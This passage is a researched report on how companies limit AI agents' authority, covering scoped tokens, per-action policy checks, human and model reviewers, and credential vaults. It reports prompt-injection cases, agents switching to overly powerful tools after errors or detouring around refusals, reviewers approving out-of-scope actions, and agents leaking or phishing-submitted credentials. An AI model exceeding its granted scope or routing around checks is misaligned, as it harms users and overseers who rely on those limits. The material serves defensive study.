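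When several checks apply to one request, it succeeds only if all of them permit it. For an agent with a delegated token, this gives

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's grant

The user's rights are what the employee may do. The agent's ceiling is the most the company lets this agent do for any user. The task's grant is what the employee delegated for the current job.

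In the invoice example, the company could set the ceiling at five operations: viewing a record, and creating, editing, deleting and submitting drafts. The employee then grants permission, for one supplier, to view the record and to create and edit drafts.

| Check | Operations | Suppliers | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's rights | 9 | 40 | 360 |
| Agent's ceiling | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Task's grant | 3 | 1 | 3 |

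The task needs only two pairs, and the third lets the agent correct its own typing errors. If the agent had only these three, the accounting system would block the forged change of bank details, the entry on the wrong supplier's record and the approval of an old payment. But the agent could still enter the wrong amount, or a forged invoice, for the right supplier.

The ceiling removes only 160 pairs, the fewest of the three checks, but it applies even when the employee is careless. An employee who clicks "Allow" on a request for every permission still can't give the agent the power to approve payments.

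The figure of three pairs also depends on the accounting system. If the system's tokens can specify operations but not suppliers, the same grant covers 3 × 40 = 120 pairs. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension developed because ordinary scopes are too coarse. The extension lets a request describe the permitted action in detail, but helps only if the service enforces those details.

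### Five levels at which to narrow

A company can narrow an agent's authority at five levels, which range from the tools it has to the work it passes on.

| Level | What the company narrows | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent has | No tool for approving payments |
| Invocation | When the agent may use a tool | Creating a draft only after downloading an invoice |
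| Argument | Which values the agent may enter | Only this supplier, and at most 5,000 dollars |
| Data returned | What a tool sends back | The supplier's name and orders, without bank details |
| Delegation | What the agent may hand on | A sub-agent may view the record but not create drafts |

Shortening the tool list is the easiest change, and it removes whole categories of harm. It does not help when the task needs a tool that can also do damage, such as a mail tool. For these cases, Wei and Xiong propose checking the arguments of each call. In their mail example, the check would refuse a message to anyone but Alice, even if a document had tricked the agent into copying someone else. If a service can't guarantee which effects particular arguments have, they propose that the check assume the broadest effect and refuse the call unless the grant covers it.

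Restricting the data returned matters because an agent can leak whatever it has read. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. A calendar tool and a workspace-wide search tool can both answer it, but the search tool also exposes emails and files to the agent.

### Permissions that change during a task

Narrow permissions granted for one task are often wrong for the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, a service that stores software projects. With an older kind of GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access. To summarize one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that project.

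In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. The agent didn't need to steal or forge anything, because its token was valid for every step. A token that could read only the public project would have stopped the attack. The case is good evidence that an over-broad token can turn one injected instruction into a serious leak, though it doesn't show how common such leaks are.

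The narrow token would fail as soon as the user asked the assistant to fix code, because that requires write access. MCP handles this with "step-up" authorization. The server refuses the request and lists the missing scopes, and the agent's software asks for a new token. Under MCP's rules, the software is supposed to request the old scopes along with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need later. A token that starts narrow can therefore become broad after a few varied tasks. A company can limit this by starting a new grant for each task.

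Asking the user to approve every added permission is a weak safeguard. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They also mention Progent, a system that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval.

One proposal gives the agent a small baseline of permissions and lets it borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each loan expires and draws on a budget that refills over time. Reading could have a weight of 1 against that budget, writing 3 and administering 9. The agent sees these weights, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or return permissions it no longer needs. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, since an agent has no natural reason to save.

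The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already had during the session. One of their combinations has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. With one part the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third outright. Returning a permission does not lower φ, because the agent still remembers what it read. Only a new session with an empty memory does.

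The invoice agent shows how strict this rule is. It reads files from outsiders and creates drafts, which already makes two parts. If the company counts supplier records as sensitive, the system would not let the agent do the whole chore in one session. The company could avoid this by keeping sensitive fields out of the agent's data, which is another reason to restrict access by field. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa present the scheme as a research proposal and leave open how well it would work in practice.

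### Which tools agents choose when they have a choice

Some of these ideas rely on the agent to prefer the less powerful option. Yang and colleagues tested whether agents do so in 544 simulated scenarios across fields such as business, databases and healthcare. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and three had excessive powers, such as skipping validation or changing many records at once. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns to finish.

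The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tool failures caused most of this behavior. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It made one model much safer on a test of harmful tasks while raising its use of overly powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this problem worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

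*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios, with each tool labeled by privilege level. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the labels halved the rate of early switching to powerful tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but mostly by delaying the switch. The share of tasks the model finished without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary raised that share to 51.1%.

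Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without labels or instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is the better way for an invoice agent to fail, because an employee can run the task again.

The high rates come from scenarios with guaranteed errors, and most real tasks have fewer errors. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors for two of the models with high rates, both used a powerful tool in fewer than 9% of scenarios. Models released since then may do better. But real websites do time out, and even a low rate adds up over thousands of tasks. A company can avoid relying on the model's choice by leaving powerful tools out of the agent's permissions, so that the system refuses any attempt to use them.

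### How well tool servers check credentials

Narrow tokens protect a service only if its server checks them. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to look for MCP servers. They contacted 28,715 candidates and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
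|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure overstates the danger somewhat, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system to anyone who connected.

They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was that new software registering automatically with the authorization server could give any return address for the one-time code. An attacker could register their own address and send a user a link to the real consent page. If the user approved, the code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token. On 81 servers, the researchers could also weaken or skip the check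 that the software redeeming a code is the software that requested it.

The 119 servers are not a random sample. All of them supported automatic registration, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which are probably better protected. The result is still a strong reason for concern about publicly reachable servers with automatic registration.

MCP's July rules address part of this. The preferred method is now to take the software's identity from a document at a fixed web address, and automatic registration remains only for compatibility with older systems. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says the revision also requires software to check which authorization server sent a response when the response includes that information.

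Existing servers do not automatically follow new rules, though. *Exposed by Design*, an August 2026 study, found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. The 380 include servers with fixed tokens or keys, and the sample differs from Zhou and colleagues', so the result is not evidence that security got worse after their study. More worryingly, *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the server without any authentication. A company should therefore test an outside tool server before giving it even narrow access to an employee's account.

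### Standards for agent identity

NIST says that companies can already use tightly scoped tokens for a single audience. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a secret key so that a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. For longer chains of agents, it points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry the limits of a grant from one service to the next.

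Official guidance on how to combine these pieces is still some way off. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, but it has not yet drafted a project description (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

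## Checking individual clicks and commands before they take effect

The token that limits the invoice agent to three pairs of operation and record doesn't help when the agent uses the accounting system's website. Each page shows every button the account has permission to use, and a click, unlike a named API operation, doesn't specify an effect that can be checked against a rule.

A separate account with a narrow role removes some of the dangerous buttons, and it is the best fix where the service offers one. But many services have only coarse roles, and some tasks need a powerful operation under particular conditions. In those cases, something has to check each action just before it takes effect. Wei and Xiong argue that this check must use a description of what the operation does, not just its name. They add that someone must review the description whenever the tool's version changes, because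 a tool's behavior can change while its name and arguments stay the same.

### Policies written before the agent runs

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system that compares each of an agent's actions with a written policy. It treats clicks, typed commands and API calls all as calls to an application function, such as "delete file".

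The work starts while developers are building the application. They write the policies themselves or have an AI model draft them. Each function gets one of three ratings. A normal function, such as reading the time, is always allowed. A dangerous one, such as resetting the system, always needs the user's confirmation. A conditional function is safe only in some circumstances, so the model predicts why a user might want it and writes rules for each of these intents. For deleting a file, the rules might be:

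| User's intent | Conditions for deleting a file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user's request names the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Remove duplicates | The file is a verified duplicate or outdated version, and a recent backup exists |

When the agent runs, a service in the operating system enforces these policies:

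1. The user gives the agent a task. A separate model reads the request, picks the matching intents and extracts details such as file names or spending limits. It does this while the agent is planning, which hides most of the delay.
2. The agent chooses an action. If the action is a click, the service finds the button at those coordinates and looks up the function behind it.
3. The service compares each rule for that function and intent with the current facts.
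4. If every rule holds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the service asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong.

A model finds the part of the application's source code that runs when someone presses each button, and ordinary analysis tools trace what that code does.

Suppose the accounting system had such policies and the employee asked the agent to enter one supplier's invoices. The button that saves new bank details belongs to a function that doesn't fit this intent. If a forged invoice led the agent to click that button, the service would block the click and could ask the employee about it.

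Other systems have a model write a new policy for each request, which adapts better to unusual tasks. To test the consistency of such policies, Gong and colleagues had a model write them several times for the same functions, with randomness set to zero. The average similarity was only 0.76, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. A company can't usefully review a policy whose meaning may change the next time the model writes it, whereas developers can correct a fixed policy once for all users.

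The researchers compared CSAgent with a system that writes its policies at run time, using three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Interface | Attacks that succeeded with run-time policies | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Command line | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo | API | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AndroidWorld | Graphical | 5.09% | 1.21% |

In the reported tests, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks on average, added 6.83% to the time taken and reduced task completion by 9.33%. These averages make CSAgent look somewhat better than ordinary averages would. The 99.36% comes from a geometric mean of the rates of successful attacks, which one very low rate pulls down. An ordinary average gives 98.9% blocked. Tasks on AgentDojo took 48.46% longer, so the ordinary average of the three slowdowns would be at least 16%.

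Each "attack" on AgentBench and AndroidWorld paired a user request with an action that didn't fit it. These tests show that the policies catch mismatches, but not that they would stop an attacker who had studied the policies. AgentDojo uses real prompt injections. Under those attacks, the agent completed the user's task in 35.48% of cases with CSAgent and 53.75% without it. Gong and colleagues attribute most of this loss to tasks that depend on web pages or emails, which CSAgent treats as untrusted. The tests ended a task at the first blocked action, but a real user could have confirmed the action and let the task continue. The loss in practice would therefore be smaller, though the user would see more prompts.

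CSAgent does not trust the agent's model, but it assumes that the user and the software around the model are trustworthy, that the operating system and applications work as intended, and that the connection to the checking service is secure. It also needs complete policies, which its developers call unrealistic. Tests exposed some gaps, which a round of revisions closed.

Local files counted as trusted in the tests, but a downloaded invoice is also a local file, so the company would have to treat downloads as untrusted. The need for source code is a greater obstacle, because the company has no access to the code of the supplier's portal or of a rented accounting system and would depend on their developers to supply the policies. CSAgent is good evidence that a check before every click can work with tolerable overhead, but an ordinary office can't yet install it for the websites it uses.

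### Several routes to one effect

A check on one button does not cover other ways of making the same change. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to give someone access to a code repository. The dialog window has a check, but a command can change the same stored settings through code that nobody connected to that check. Similarly, an accounting system might refuse a new bank account number in its supplier form but accept it in an imported spreadsheet.

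An agent may find such a detour without bad intent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal.

Zhu and Wang's solution starts with an inventory. The operator begins where a change becomes permanent, such as the database of supplier records, and works backward to every dialog, command, script and API call that can cause it. Each of these is a route, and every route must pass through a shared checkpoint. An action then goes through two stages, prepare and commit:

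1. The checkpoint translates the action into a standard description of its effect. The ten fields include who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. If a field is missing, the checkpoint refuses the action.
2. It compares the effect with what the user granted and with what the agent has already done. If both allow it, the checkpoint records the current state of the resource and issues a single-use ticket for this effect by this route.
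3. Just before the change becomes permanent, a component next to the database translates the action again and compares it with the ticket. It refuses if the action differs, the grant has expired or the record has changed in the meantime.
4. The database makes the change and returns a receipt.

Two ways of making the same change may have different default settings, so a ticket for one is not valid for the other. If an agent prepares a change in the dialog and then tries to complete it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to start again.

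Comparing each action with earlier ones catches harmful combinations. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document in the browser and to send a message from the command line. The system labels what the agent has read and blocks any message that would send labeled content to an outsider, unless the grant covers that disclosure.

Zhu and Wang registered 12 kinds of effect on five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scripted scenarios through two versions of the software and got the expected result in all 3,464 traces: 960 changes went through, 192 went through after a new prepare stage, and the system refused 2,312. They also calculated that, among simpler designs, a check on one interface alone would handle 33.3% of the scenarios correctly, and one policy shared by all interfaces would handle 83.1%. The shared policy's 292 errors are switches between routes, records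 that changed after approval, and harmful combinations.

The researchers chose the mix of scenarios, so the 33.3% is not an estimate of how often real agents get past a check. The perfect score shows that the software follows its design, but not that it withstands attackers. Zhu and Wang have also kept the code and traces private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The guarantees cover only declared routes, because the proofs assume that the inventory matches the real system exactly. If the operator forgets to list the spreadsheet import, the proofs don't cover it. An unrestricted command line can't be in the inventory, since nobody can list in advance what every possible command does. Zhu and Wang advise operators to offer a fixed set of commands or leave the command line out.

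The protocol therefore suits a company that runs its own accounting software and knows it well. A company that rents the software is better off with a permission that the service itself enforces. If the agent's account may not change bank details, the service should refuse the change however the agent attempts it.

### Page layouts that lead agents to accept too much

Sometimes a click grants authority, as when a page asks whether an app may see one photo or all of them. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the look of such a page changes what agents choose. Their seven scenarios included sharing photos, files and a location. In each, the agent needed a permission to finish its task and could grant the minimum access, grant broader access, or refuse. The researchers changed which option was highlighted or already selected, but kept the options' wording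 and effects the same.

The table gives the share of runs in which agents chose the minimum permission, in the scenarios that required only one.

| Page and safeguard | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral page | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Broad option highlighted and preselected | 26% | 12% | 40% |
| Same, with an instruction to grant the minimum | 68% | 22% | 56% |
| Same, with the agent checking its own choice | 40% | 26% | 98% |
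| Same, with a text-only second opinion | 96% | 100% | 100% |

On the page that favored the broad option, the unprotected agents still finished 98% to 100% of their tasks, so a company that measured only completed work would not notice a problem. This can happen without an attacker, because website owners often highlight the option that suits them.

For the second opinion, the agent lists the options as plain text, and another copy of the model, which never sees the page, chooses from the list. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and the copy that saw only text makes the final choice. This worked very well when a task needed one permission, but it failed with the small Qwen3.5-9B when a task needed two. With the broad options preselected, Qwen3.5-9B never finished a two-permission task with the right permissions, while GPT6-Luna always did.

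Pages that preselected the minimum permission caused a different problem. On these pages, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the right permission in 96% of runs but finished only 64% of the tasks. The experiment tested three fairly modest models on pages built for the purpose, and stronger agents may do better. Still, the results are another reason for the employee, rather than the agent, to approve grants.

Agents are also poor at judging whether to make the final click. *SEAM* (2026) tested models on tasks in which a fact about a person made it harmful to confirm a form. When asked about the fact, models stated it correctly in 84% to 95% of tasks. When asked whether to go ahead, they answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact was in the site record on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. A check before the final click therefore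 has to include the relevant facts from earlier screens.

### What a person should approve and what they need to see

Many products leave the last check to a person. The case for this is that people know what they want and can object to something no rule covers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision improved avoidance of manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's plan and its actions, which were shown side by side, and often missing actions.

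Approval can also save time, because a person who finds an error halfway through has less work to redo. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for separate, explicit rules for five kinds of action: transferring money, deleting things, handling credentials, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. It also recommends showing users the plan before work with serious consequences starts and letting them interrupt the work at any time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and ruling some out entirely. It presents this as an idea to test rather than a proven method.

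Approval prompts often fail because they show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

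For a change of bank details, a useful prompt would state:

- the exact change, with the old and new account numbers
- the supplier it affects, and the next payment that would go to the new account
- where the new number came from, such as an invoice downloaded that morning
- whether anyone can undo the change, and until when

*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. The details shown should come from the accounting system or the checking software, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Approval should cover only the action shown, as with Zhu and Wang's tickets. Like consent to a token, it should come from outside the agent's environment.

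Clear prompts are not enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

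| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model for routine actions, the person for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules that the person writes | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The model in the middle row sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for approval, but people approved 46.1% of them.

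Eighteen prompts are too few for fatigue alone to explain the approvals. People probably approved actions that seemed helpful. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass. The simulation spent no real money, which may have made them more willing to approve spending. Group assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group.

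The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The invoice agent's ceiling likewise rules out changes to bank details and payment approvals without a prompt.

### Approval fatigue

The 93% approval rate for prompts that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. The page omits the number of users, the period covered and the share of prompts that should have been refused.

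A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 93 of 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 93. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people pay more attention to whole plans than to single commands, although they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

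In a much better test described on the same page, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files would probably do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated alternative. Still, the decline during a session is strong evidence of fatigue.

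Habit may also build up over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approve more of it and comment less as they gain experience. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. But the agents' code may also have improved, and the study calls its evidence for habituation suggestive.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch off the control. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had turned on a mode that approves everything. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so software that learns from them could wrongly treat them as consent.

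### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Claude Code skips the review for edits inside the project folder and for actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. For other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and hidden instructions on a web page never reach the reviewer. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session,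 the user has to decide.

In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

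The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), far more than the human testers did. It allowed only six that a tester had refused, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also had an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Against that model, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests that a reviewer helps a more vulnerable model considerably.

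An independent test had less favorable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files from experiments. The requests often left out a limit, such as deleting only the user's own files. The LLM reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

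Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Misses in Claude Code fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict in the second pass and the product treats a refusal as a block. Adding one sentence about the permitted scope to each request worked much better. The table shows the reviewers' decisions on the same recorded actions before and after this change.

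| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The earlier 54% for Claude Code comes from the original run, in which its reviewer let through 13 of 24 actions. The reviewer let through 10 and 16 of the same actions in two other runs, so its decisions depend partly on chance.

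The two sets of results are compatible, because reviewers seem to be good at recognizing obvious danger but poor at guessing unstated limits. Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, while Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested actions that were wrong only because they exceeded a limit. In 132 of their 143 out-of-scope cases, that limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

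Stating the limits also helped the agents, which attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the extra sentence. The company can do the same by writing into each task that the agent may create drafts for this supplier and do nothing else. But even with explicit limits, reviewers approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions, so review is useful alongside narrow permissions but does not replace them.

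For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. In the invoice example, the employee already checks each draft before paying. This check is more likely to work than a stream of approval prompts, because the employee sees the complete result, can compare it with the invoice and makes the payment without the agent.

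## Keeping passwords and tokens out of the agent's reach

Checking the invoice agent's clicks and commands can stop it from changing a supplier's bank details, but only while it works through software the company controls. If the agent reveals the employee's password, an attacker can sign in from another computer, where those checks don't apply. Most passwords, tokens and keys are bearer credentials, meaning they work for anyone who has a copy.

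Credential isolation is meant to prevent such copies. It is an arrangement in which the agent can use a credential but cannot read it.

### Where an agent can read a secret

An agent can read a secret that appears in the text or images its model receives, or that code running in its environment can find. There are at least seven places where this happens:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An employee pastes an API key into the task description |
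| Screenshot | A login page shows a one-time code while the agent types it |
| Form field | A script reads the value of a password field that the screen shows as dots |
| Environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts) | A startup script passes an API key to every program on the machine |
| Mounted file | A shared project folder contains a file with the database password |
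| Browser profile | A copied profile includes the cookies for an employee's mail account |
| Log | A helper script prints a login token while it runs |

A secret is hard to remove once it is in the prompt. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out that agent software may copy a pasted key into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages.

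Secrets in files and environment variables are often left over from earlier use. An audit of the healthcare deployment in *Caging the Agents* found keys in startup scripts, in project folders and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, because many command-line tools store their logins in ordinary text files.

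A browser profile poses less risk if the agent starts with a clean browser instead of the user's own. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), such an agent's access is mostly limited to the sessions it opens during the task.

Some software tries to hide secrets only from the model. Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents, gives the model only the names of secrets, and the model calls a function that types the value. The framework also removes known values from the text it returns to the model, even if they are reversed or in a common encoding. But according to its documentation, "screenshots are not redacted", so a value in a visible field still reaches the model as part of an image. The arrangement is also not a sandbox, according to the documentation, and code that the model writes can read the values from the memory of the process that runs it.

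### How often credentials leak

The largest independent measurement, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers the ready-made skills that agents load for particular jobs. The researchers searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226 for risky handling of credentials, then ran the 3,156 suspicious ones in containers with fake credentials. They confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

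Printed output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the careless skills. Programmers often print a token to check that their code works. On an ordinary computer, only the programmer sees it, but agent software feeds printed output back to the model. One skill for Google's office programs printed the user's tokens, and an attacker could get them by having the agent repeat that output.

The true share of skills that leak credentials may be higher than 3.1%, since the researchers ran only the skills their search had flagged. The figure also doesn't show how often users lose credentials, because it counts unused and popular skills equally.

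Agents also type secrets into the wrong websites. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models logins for fictional services and sent them to real and fake login pages. All seven, including Claude Opus 4.8, submitted account information to fake pages. They did so even when the task was only to sort an inbox and nobody had asked them to sign in.

In another 768 scenarios, a phishing email referred to a real task, such as paying a bill, that the agent could complete at a trusted address. Depending on the model, agents completed the task safely in 0% to 27.7% of cases. The researchers chose the mix of tricks, so these rates don't apply to a real inbox. They are still good evidence against giving agents passwords as text and trusting them to recognize the right page.

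Reports from outside the laboratory are less precise. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though some may be fakes or examples. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the programming tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The code used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

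### A proxy that adds the credential

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how a command-line program in the sandbox can use a key from the vault without containing it. For Notion, an online workspace for documents, the process works like this:

1. Setup: A developer stores the Notion key in the vault and lists the addresses that may receive it. Only the vault holds the key.
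2. Start: The sandbox receives an environment variable with a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
3. Request: The agent runs the Notion program, which sends a request with the placeholder where the key belongs. The key is still in the vault.
4. Substitution: A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the key. The proxy now holds the key too.
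5. Delivery: Notion receives the key and carries out the request. The sandbox gets only the response.

If a malicious web page causes the agent to send its environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets the placeholder. OpenAI offers a vault with the same design, and *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes Google's version. For companies that run agents on their own machines, Anthropic recommends placing a similar proxy outside the agent's environment.

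A careless setup can still reveal the key. Services usually read a key from a request's headers, the lines that come before the content. Unless the developer limits substitution to the headers, Anthropic's proxy also replaces placeholders in the content. A hijacked agent could then write the placeholder into a Notion page, and the proxy would replace it with the real key, which anyone with access to the page, including the agent, could read.

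Credentials can also enter the sandbox in a service's response. If a program uses the hidden key to obtain a temporary token, that token arrives in readable form. Some services also repeat a request's headers, which can include the key, in their error messages. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a filter that masks certain keys in responses, including several encoded forms of those keys, but warns that the filter cannot recognize every way a service might transform a key.

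Placeholders also cause problems for programs that calculate with a key. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require a signature that the program computes from the key. A program that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the proxy can't fix it by swapping text.

### Why encryption complicates the proxy

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts data between the program and the service. An ordinary proxy relays the encrypted data but can't read or change it, so it can't insert a key.

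Anthropic's guide describes a proxy that handles the encryption itself. The program in the sandbox makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts the request and adds the key. The proxy then makes a second encrypted connection to the service. Normally, the program would refuse the first connection because the proxy can't prove that it is the service, so the operator has to install a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs trust the proxy.

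Such a proxy can read everything that passes through it, including documents and other logins, so an attacker who takes it over gains far more than one key. Routing all traffic through the proxy also takes work, because some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, and the operator has to redirect their traffic at the network level.

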